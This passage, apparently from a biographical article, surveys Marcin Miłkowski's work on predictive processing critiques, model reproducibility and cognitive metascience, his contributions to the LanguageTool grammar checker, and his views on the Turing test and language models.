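4. Even the hierarchical version rules out too little. Modellers can adjust it to fit any finding, including effects that don't exist.
5. Predictive processing is therefore a framework for building models, which might help someone develop a theory later.

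The fourth step matters most, and part of the case for it is the complete class theorem from statistics. Roughly, any sensible way of making decisions is the best one for some set of prior beliefs and preferences. If a man takes an umbrella out on a sunny day, a modeller can say he strongly expected rain. If he had left it at home, the modeller could have said he expected sunshine. The explanation works either way because the modeller chose the expectation after seeing what the man did. In *Testable or bust*, a short summary of the second paper, Litwin and Miłkowski say this theorem may be largely responsible for "the modeling mess".

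A defender of predictive processing can reply that no framework rules out much by itself. Physicists can write differential equations for orbits that no planet follows, and they test particular equations rather than the whole of calculus. Likewise, researchers draw models from predictive processing and test them one at a time.

Litwin's own experiments illustrate this reply. In the rubber hand illusion, people feel that a fake hand is theirs when an experimenter strokes it in time with their hidden real hand. Many models of the illusion assume that the brain combines visual and bodily signals and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. If so, people with a less precise sense of where their hand is should feel the illusion more strongly. Paweł Motyka and Litwin found in 2019 that this precision made no difference. The defender can say that a specific model failed a test, and that models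 should be able to fail. Litwin and Miłkowski could ask whether anyone gave up predictive processing as a result.

Litwin and Miłkowski accept much of the reply. They call it "absolutely fine" to use predictive processing as a framework, provided that it is productive and doesn't constantly need patching. But a defender who claims only this has given up the claim that made the theory exciting, that it explains how the brain works in general. To support that claim, they say, researchers should work out how the brain passes messages between levels, because this gives the theory content that experiments can test.

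The scientist Jakub Limanowski responded in detail to their criticism of a study he had published with Blankenburg in 2015. He said the criticism rested largely on misinterpretation, and they replied on the project blog of the Institute of Philosophy and Sociology.

With Wiktor Rorot and Tomasz Korbak, they also criticised the neuroscientist Karl Friston's related idea of using a statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, to define where a system such as an organism ends and its surroundings begin. They argued that researchers would need a full formal description of the system before they could find its boundary, according to the abstract on PhilPeople.

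### What modellers should share

Scientists also need to be able to check each other's models. Miłkowski wrote about this in 2018 with Hohol and Witold Hensel, with whom he had translated a book of philosophical essays in 2009. Their article, in the *Journal of Computational Neuroscience*, distinguishes two kinds of check. A model is *replicable* if other researchers get the same output from the original code and data. It is *reproducible* if they can rebuild it without the original code. (Many scientists use the two words the other way round.)

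Suppose a laboratory publishes a model of how rats navigate, and the program contains a setting that the article doesn't mention. The model is replicable, because anyone who runs the program will get the published result. But a team that writes its own program from the article will get a different result, and may then discover that the published one depended on the hidden setting.

Hensel, Hohol and Miłkowski think poor reproducibility is the greater threat to long-term progress. They think the main problem is that articles leave out crucial information, so publishing all the code wouldn't solve it. They ask modellers to include all the relevant parts of the code in their reports, and only those, according to Cognitive Metascience, the GitHub page of Miłkowski's research group.

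This is a sensible aim, but modellers don't always know which details are relevant. In the example, the first laboratory may not have known that the setting mattered. A selective article with the complete code in a public archive would allow both kinds of check, though people who can point to an archive may take less care over the article.

In 2022 Hensel, Miłkowski and Nowakowski responded to Tal Yarkoni, who had argued that psychologists often draw general conclusions that their experiments don't support. The three called his remedies half-measures because they thought the problem arises from experimenters underrating theory. They said psychologists should develop better theories and could start from fairly mundane claims.

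### Theories as tools for thinking

That raises the question of what makes a theory good, which cognitive metascience studies. Miłkowski's answer starts from *cognitive artifacts*, things people make to help them think, such as maps and calendars. In 2019 he and Hohol studied two from ancient Greek geometry, lettered diagrams and the fixed phrases that geometers repeated from proof to proof. The letters connect each step of the text to the drawing, and the phrases limit what the next step can be. Hohol and Miłkowski argued that these devices helped different people check the same proof and agree on it, so an account of geometrical reasoning has to cover more than what happens in one person's head.

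In *Cognitive Artifacts and Their Virtues in Scientific Practice* (2022), Miłkowski extended the idea to scientific models, hypotheses and theories. In *Cognitive Metascience* (2023), he added that a theory always goes beyond the data and that different theories serve different purposes, so scientists should judge them by different standards. The table gives the main kinds.

| Kind of theory | Its job | What it can do without |
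|---|---|---|
| Theory of data | Describing or classifying what needs explaining, as a psychiatric manual does | Leading to new discoveries |
| Heuristic theory | Suggesting hypotheses | Being right most of the time |
| Model-motivating theory | Giving a general scheme for building models | Making specific predictions |
| Explanatory theory | Explaining why something happens | Very broad scope |
| Predictive theory | Predicting new data | Explaining them |

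Embodied cognition reappears here as a source of heuristics, and predictive processing as a theory that motivates models. This is a more favorable assessment of predictive processing than the one in the papers with Litwin, but consistent with them.

Miłkowski tries out the scheme on ego depletion, the claim that using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. Almost 600 published studies had reported the effect before a large replication across many laboratories failed to find it in 2016. The theory of data might be wrong, in which case the effect doesn't exist. The experimental task might have been unsuitable, as the main proponent, Roy Baumeister, maintains, or the statistics might be at fault. The explanation that self-control uses up glucose also has a problem, because glucose levels can't change that much in so short a time. Miłkowski admits that a failed replication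 may not show which of these is to blame. Researchers can use his scheme to work out what to check, but they still need further evidence to decide.

He also searches large collections of scientific writing to find out what standards scientists actually use. In a collection of open-access articles, he found that researchers write about "predictive understanding" as well as "explanatory understanding". He and Rorot later argued that philosophers had overlooked predictive understanding. He also looked up the adjectives that scientists apply to experimental protocols, such as "identical", "suitable" and "consistent". This second search is less convincing, because he concludes that researchers should check whether protocols are open and interoperable. Neither word is on his list, so that advice must come from somewhere else.

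Peer reviews are a more promising source, since reviewers have to say what they think is wrong with a study. In 2022, Miłkowski and K. Jasieński released collections of published reviews from eLife, PLoS and the publisher MDPI. In 2023, they and R. Depta released a much larger collection of MDPI reviews. Cognitive Metascience calls it probably the largest collection of open peer reviews. It covers only reviews the publisher made public, and reviewers may be more polite when they know anyone can read them.

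Even a perfect record of what reviewers demand wouldn't show that they are right to demand it. Miłkowski and Nowakowski address this problem in "Tracking norms" (*Synthese*, 2025). They judge a rule of scientific practice by how well it helps to solve a particular problem in a particular field. For example, to assess the rule that psychologists should publish their plans before collecting data, researchers could track whether it has reduced false findings, build computer models of research communities with and without it, and analyse how scientists write about it. These are the paper's three digital methods, applied to an invented case.

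Although his scheme includes many kinds of theory, Miłkowski (2024) argues in *A Delicate Balancing Act* that *integrative pluralism* is unstable. Integrative pluralists hold that scientists should keep several partial explanations and connect them where they can. They connect explanations because they value virtues such as systematicity, but the same virtues give them a reason to go on connecting until they have one theory. If they stop earlier to keep several explanations, they lose some of the systematicity and other virtues they wanted.

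A pluralist could answer that people often balance competing aims, and that a position isn't wrong just because it is hard to balance. A model of place cells may explain one thing in depth because it ignores everything else the rat does. Pluralism still has supporters, to judge by *Defense of Integrative Pluralism in the Cognitive Sciences*, which cites Miłkowski's paper.

Miłkowski's current project, *Theorizing the Mind*, should provide the detailed evidence that this work has lacked. In his public description, he promises a "Functional Atlas of Theories" for the sciences of the brain and mind. It will list the kinds of theory, what each is for, its virtues and vices, and trade-offs, such as when a theory has to give up some accuracy to stay simple. He plans to combine close study of leading research with computer analysis of thousands of articles, and to publish the atlas as a book. In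 May 2026 he listed no publications from that year, though he had a chapter on peer review with J. Klimczyk forthcoming.

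## LanguageTool and his views on language technology and AI

Miłkowski helped develop LanguageTool, a program that checks grammar, spelling and style. Daniel Naber, a German developer, began it as his diploma thesis in 2003 and wrote the first version in Python. The current version is in Java. Miłkowski was giving talks on Polish writing errors by April 2007, and by 2008 he was working with Naber. According to Miłkowski, the two won a Gold Award for LanguageTool that year from Sun Microsystems, in its innovation programme for the free office suite OpenOffice.org.

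### How the checker finds mistakes

An ordinary spelling checker looks up each word separately, so it misses any mistake that is itself a real word. In *W sieci słów* ("In a Web of Words"), a 2012 article for general readers, Miłkowski gives the example of "rządny władzy", written by mistake for "żądny władzy" ("hungry for power"). The two adjectives sound the same, but "rządny" is a rare word for "thrifty", so the checker finds it in the dictionary and accepts it.

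LanguageTool can catch the mistake because it also looks at the neighbouring words. The table shows how this could work for the sentence "Jan jest rządny władzy" ("Jan is hungry for power", misspelt).

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Split the text into sentences and words | One sentence of four words |
| List each word's possible grammatical forms | "rządny" is an adjective; "władzy" is the genitive, dative or locative of "władza" (power) |
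| Narrow these by context | "władzy" isn't locative, because Polish uses that case only after a preposition |
| Look for known error patterns | A form of "rządny" comes before "władzy", so the checker suggests "żądny" |

A pattern using the base form "rządny" also covers the feminine "rządna" and the plural "rządni". But a rule against "rządny" before any genitive noun would also flag the correct phrase "rządnego gospodarza" ("of a thrifty farmer").

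Contributors write many of the rules as patterns in XML, a structured text format. As Miłkowski explains in *Automating rule generation for grammar checkers* (2011), a pattern can test a word's spelling, base form or grammatical form, and can include exceptions or skip over words. He also says that LanguageTool only slightly narrows down the possible grammatical forms of words, because grammar checking has special requirements. One likely reason is that narrowing them down on the assumption that the sentence is correct might discard the form that reveals the mistake.

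LanguageTool looks for typical errors rather than checking whether a whole sentence is grammatical, so it's easy to invent an ungrammatical sentence that it accepts. But contributors don't need a complete formal grammar or a deep parser (a program that analyses the full structure of a sentence). A few volunteers can write a hundred useful rules for a small language long before anyone has formalised its grammar. In *Developing an open-source, rule-based proofreading tool*, Miłkowski (2010) presented this approach as a way to help countries where commercial language software was unavailable or too expensive.

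### What Miłkowski contributed

LanguageTool's own page lists 24 people in the core team, including Naber and Miłkowski, and about a hundred other contributors. Miłkowski worked mainly on Polish and on tools that could also be used for other languages. In 2012 LanguageTool had more than 1,000 rules for Polish, but he said they were still far from complete.

According to Rutkowski in *Evaluation of basic modules for isolated spelling error correction in Polish texts*, problems with Polish word forms also prompted several extensions to the program's structure, and as a result it suits Polish fairly well. He adds that it can make mistakes on tweets, because they are full of emoticons and newly invented words.

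In 2009, Miłkowski and Jarosław Lipski presented their work on splitting text into sentences, which can be difficult because a full stop doesn't always end a sentence. In "Spotkałem prof. Nowaka" ("I met Prof. Nowak"), the stop belongs to an abbreviation, although a capital letter follows it. A checker that split the sentence there could no longer compare the words on either side. Miłkowski and Lipski used SRX, a standard format for segmentation rules that translation software also uses. Each SRX rule specifies the text before and after a possible break and whether to split there.

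The checker needs a dictionary to list a word's possible forms. Miłkowski created one, Morfologik, and released it under a free licence. A group of linguists that included Zygmunt Saloni and Marcin Woliński had made another, the Grammatical Dictionary of Polish. Miłkowski says that theirs described the grammar better, but that developers of free software could use his in their programs. The two groups combined their dictionaries as PoliMorf during the European project CESAR, on which he worked at the Institute of Computer Science. PoliMorf had more than 400,000 words and over four million inflected forms, and in 2012 it was the largest dictionary of its kind for Polish. He and Dawid Weiss released a later version, Polimorfologik 2.1, in 2016.

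### Learning rules from people's mistakes

Writing rules by hand takes a long time, and by 2009 Miłkowski was trying to automate some of it. Rule writers often start from usage dictionaries, but these go out of date. Miłkowski found that Polish ones still included warnings against clichés of Soviet propaganda that hardly anyone used any more. They also left out new errors, including some caused by spelling checkers. For example, a checker may change "technohumanizm", a correctly formed new word, to the incorrect "techno humanizm".

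He used transformation-based learning, a method best known from Eric Brill's work on labelling parts of speech. The program starts with a text containing errors and the correct version. It tries many rules that fit a few templates, such as "change word A to word B if word C comes before it", and keeps the one that improves the text most. It repeats this to build a ranked list of rules.

His English data came from the Holbrook corpus, a small collection of schoolchildren's writing with the errors marked. The rules that the program learned directly from it were poor. One changed every "Jame" to "James". The corpus was so small that a single annotation mistake could also produce a bad rule. An annotator had marked the correct "to" in "went to the pictures" as a mistake for "two", and the program learned a rule about the two words from it.

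Miłkowski then tried a mixed method. He took only the pairs of confused words from the error corpus, such as "and" and "end", and inserted these confusions into a large, clean text, which gave the program far more examples to learn from. One of its new rules changed "end" to "and" shortly after a comma, and in training it made 4,845 correct changes and no wrong ones.

He also ran both methods on a much larger set of Polish errors, which he had collected from the whole revision history of Polish Wikipedia. When editors often make the same small change, they are usually correcting a mistake. (Sometimes they are only applying Wikipedia's typographical conventions, and a general checker should ignore those changes.)

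He tested the rules on ordinary text from the Brown corpus of English and the corpus behind the *Frequency Dictionary of Polish*. Precision is the share of flagged errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the rules flag.

| Language | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Direct | 0% | 0% |
| English | Mixed | 38% | 100% |
| Polish | Direct | 0.34% | 100% |
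| Polish | Mixed | 34.65% | 100% |

A rule can achieve perfect recall by flagging a word every time it occurs. The direct Polish rules did almost exactly that, and only about one in 300 of their alarms was right. The mixed rules were much better, but a writer would still have had to dismiss roughly two false alarms for every real mistake.

In training, the mixed rules had reached a precision of almost 100% in both languages, so the problems appeared only on new text. One rule changed "end" to "and" shortly before a full stop. It was right all 839 times in training, but it would also flag the correct sentence "We stayed until the end." Miłkowski suspected that the program had too few examples to learn the rule properly.

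People therefore had to throw out or narrow many of the rules. Some of this work could be automated, because Miłkowski had kept every rule on the list. Keeping only those with many examples would probably have raised precision and lowered recall. People could also make good rules more general, since LanguageTool's patterns can express more than the learned rules could.

The method did have successes. When Miłkowski deleted "się" from Polish text, the program learned where to put it back, and almost all the verbs in its rules were reflexive verbs that need it. He also found that the best learned rules were sometimes simpler than the ones written by linguists. He and his colleagues were gradually adding the useful learned rules to LanguageTool.

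Later researchers used neural networks for similar problems. Rutkowski tested several methods on misspelt words from the revision history of Polish Wikipedia, without the surrounding text. His best neural network corrected 68% of the words, compared with 35% for choosing the closest word in a dictionary. He left out LanguageTool because its use of context would have given it an unfair advantage.

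### Neural methods and new owners

By 2018, LanguageTool's developers were also using AI to catch commonly confused words such as "ad" and "add", the kind of error Miłkowski had worked on in 2009. They combined it with hand-written patterns, statistics about unusual word sequences, and Java code for errors too complex for a pattern. The checker could detect, for example, that "Thursday, 27 June 2017" is wrong because that day was a Tuesday. According to the project's 2018 Google Summer of Code page, *Style and grammar checker*, the developers expected AI to become their main way of finding errors.

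The project had also become a business by then. Anyone can still download the open-source program, but a paid version, LanguageTool Premium, uses proprietary code and finds more errors in English and German. The American company Learneo bought LanguageTool in April 2023. Open-source releases have continued, including version 6.8 on 5 May 2026. The checker now supports 31 languages.

Miłkowski seems to have been most active in the project's first decade. In 2014 he and Naber gave a talk at Wikimania, the Wikipedia community's conference, about correcting grammar semi-automatically. LanguageTool still lists him in its core team, but the list honours everyone who has contributed over 18 years, so it doesn't show who is working on the program now. His CV mentions no post at the company.

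### Turing's test as a way to change a concept

Engineers can measure whether a grammar checker is improving, but progress towards a machine that thinks is much harder to define. Alan Turing suggested a test for this in 1950, in which a judge holds a written conversation and has to decide whether the other party is a machine or a human. Miłkowski (2022) argues in *Turing’s Conceptual Engineering* that the test was meant to change people's concept of intelligence.

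"Conceptual engineering" means improving a concept instead of describing how people already use it. Turing remarked that if the ordinary meaning of the words determined the answer to "Can machines think?", we could settle the question with an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. Ludwig Wittgenstein had said that talk of a machine thinking seemed nonsensical, like asking what colour the number 3 is. Turing wanted to revise the concept so that the question would make sense and the answer could be yes.

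Miłkowski calls the Turing test an "intuition pump", Dennett's term for a thought experiment that leads people towards a particular intuition. Dennett recommends varying the details of a thought experiment to see which matter. Written messages hide the machine's body, so the judge has only the conversation to go on. The conversation can be about anything, which makes the test hard for a narrow program. Parry, a program from the 1970s, imitated a paranoid patient well, but Miłkowski doesn't count it as a milestone towards general artificial intelligence. Turing also wanted judges who knew little about machines, so they would not bring expert preconceptions to the conversation.

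On this reading, the test can serve its purpose even if nobody runs it, because readers who can imagine a machine passing have already accepted that machine intelligence is conceivable. Whether any machine is actually intelligent is a separate question, and Miłkowski thinks Turing sometimes conflated the two.

Critics such as Ned Block and the novelist Stanisław Lem objected that a machine might pass the Turing test by unintelligent means, for instance by looking up ready-made replies in a table. Miłkowski doubts that a table could handle half an hour of open conversation, especially since it wouldn't keep track of what had already been said. This doesn't quite answer Block, who imagined a table of whole conversations, which would be impossibly large but would keep track of what had been said.

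He is more persuasive about why language technologists have mostly ignored the Turing test. They can score a translation program by comparing its output with human translations, and a grammar checker by its precision and recall. The Turing test gives them no comparable score, and they can't easily break it into smaller tasks. So a team whose program failed would learn little about how close it had come to passing.

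The second half of the paper applies language technology to Turing's own writing. Miłkowski collected about 185,000 words of it and analysed them with SketchEngine, a program that treats words as similar if they occur in similar grammatical contexts. He wanted to know why Turing wrote about "intelligence" rather than "mind", and whether Turing meant the test as a definition.

In Turing's writing, "intelligence" was close to words about learning and memory, while "mind" was close to "child", "brain" and "mathematician". Miłkowski suggests that Turing chose "intelligence" because it had fewer philosophical associations. The words closest to "definition" were "test" and "example". He concludes that Turing's test is very nearly an operational definition, which defines something by a procedure for detecting it, even though Turing said he didn't want to define thinking.

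The second conclusion is shaky because words can occur in similar phrases without having similar meanings. People "give" both definitions and examples, for instance, but an example of a triangle isn't a definition of one. The corpus is also small, with only 25 occurrences of "intelligent". When Miłkowski tried word2vec, another common method, the closest words to "intelligence" included "near", "during" and "bury". He attributes this to the shortage of data and admits that the technology gave him no groundbreaking insight into Turing's choice of words. His case for conceptual engineering is stronger because it rests mostly on a close reading of the 1950 paper.

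### Language models and neural networks

Miłkowski has been cautious about how well computers understand language. In his 2012 article he discussed "The box is in the pen", where "pen" means a child's playpen. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel believed no computer could translate this sentence properly. Google's statistical system translated "pen" as an enclosure, which Miłkowski thought was not bad. Translatica, a rule-based Polish system, translated it as a writing pen.

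Although he had spent years on a rule-based checker, Miłkowski thought that statistical methods were driving practical progress. But he saw no chance that a computer would soon understand or produce Polish as well as a typical Pole, and he wasn't sure that full understanding was possible. In 2019 he gave a talk to translators on the limits of machine translation without understanding.

By June 2022 Miłkowski was calling the language of large neural networks "remarkably fluent", but he added in a note to the Turing paper that they were still unreliable on common-sense questions and failed to keep track of a conversation. ChatGPT came out five months later, and today's models can follow long conversations, so the last criticism is out of date. None of the five papers and chapters he lists for 2025 has language models in its title.

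His most directly relevant later work is a 2024 chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Causality and Causal Methods*, which compares prediction and explanation in theoretical neuroscience and language technology. LanguageTool illustrates the difference, since its rule for "rządny władzy" could catch the mistake every time without explaining how a Polish reader notices it. The lack of an explanation would be a serious defect in a model of the reader's brain, at least on Miłkowski's mechanistic account of computation, but it isn't one in a proofreading tool.

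Neural networks raise a further problem because even their developers may not know how they produce their output. Marcin Rabiza, whose research grant and doctorate Miłkowski supervises, is working on this. Rabiza's chapter in *Ethical Aspects of AI* (2025), from Instytut Problemów Współczesnej Cywilizacji, takes a mechanistic perspective on explainable AI, the attempt to make AI systems' decisions understandable. The chapter deals with decomposing deep neural networks. For a network that corrects "ad" to "add", a mechanistic explanation would identify the parts that respond to the neighbouring words and show how they work together to produce the correction.
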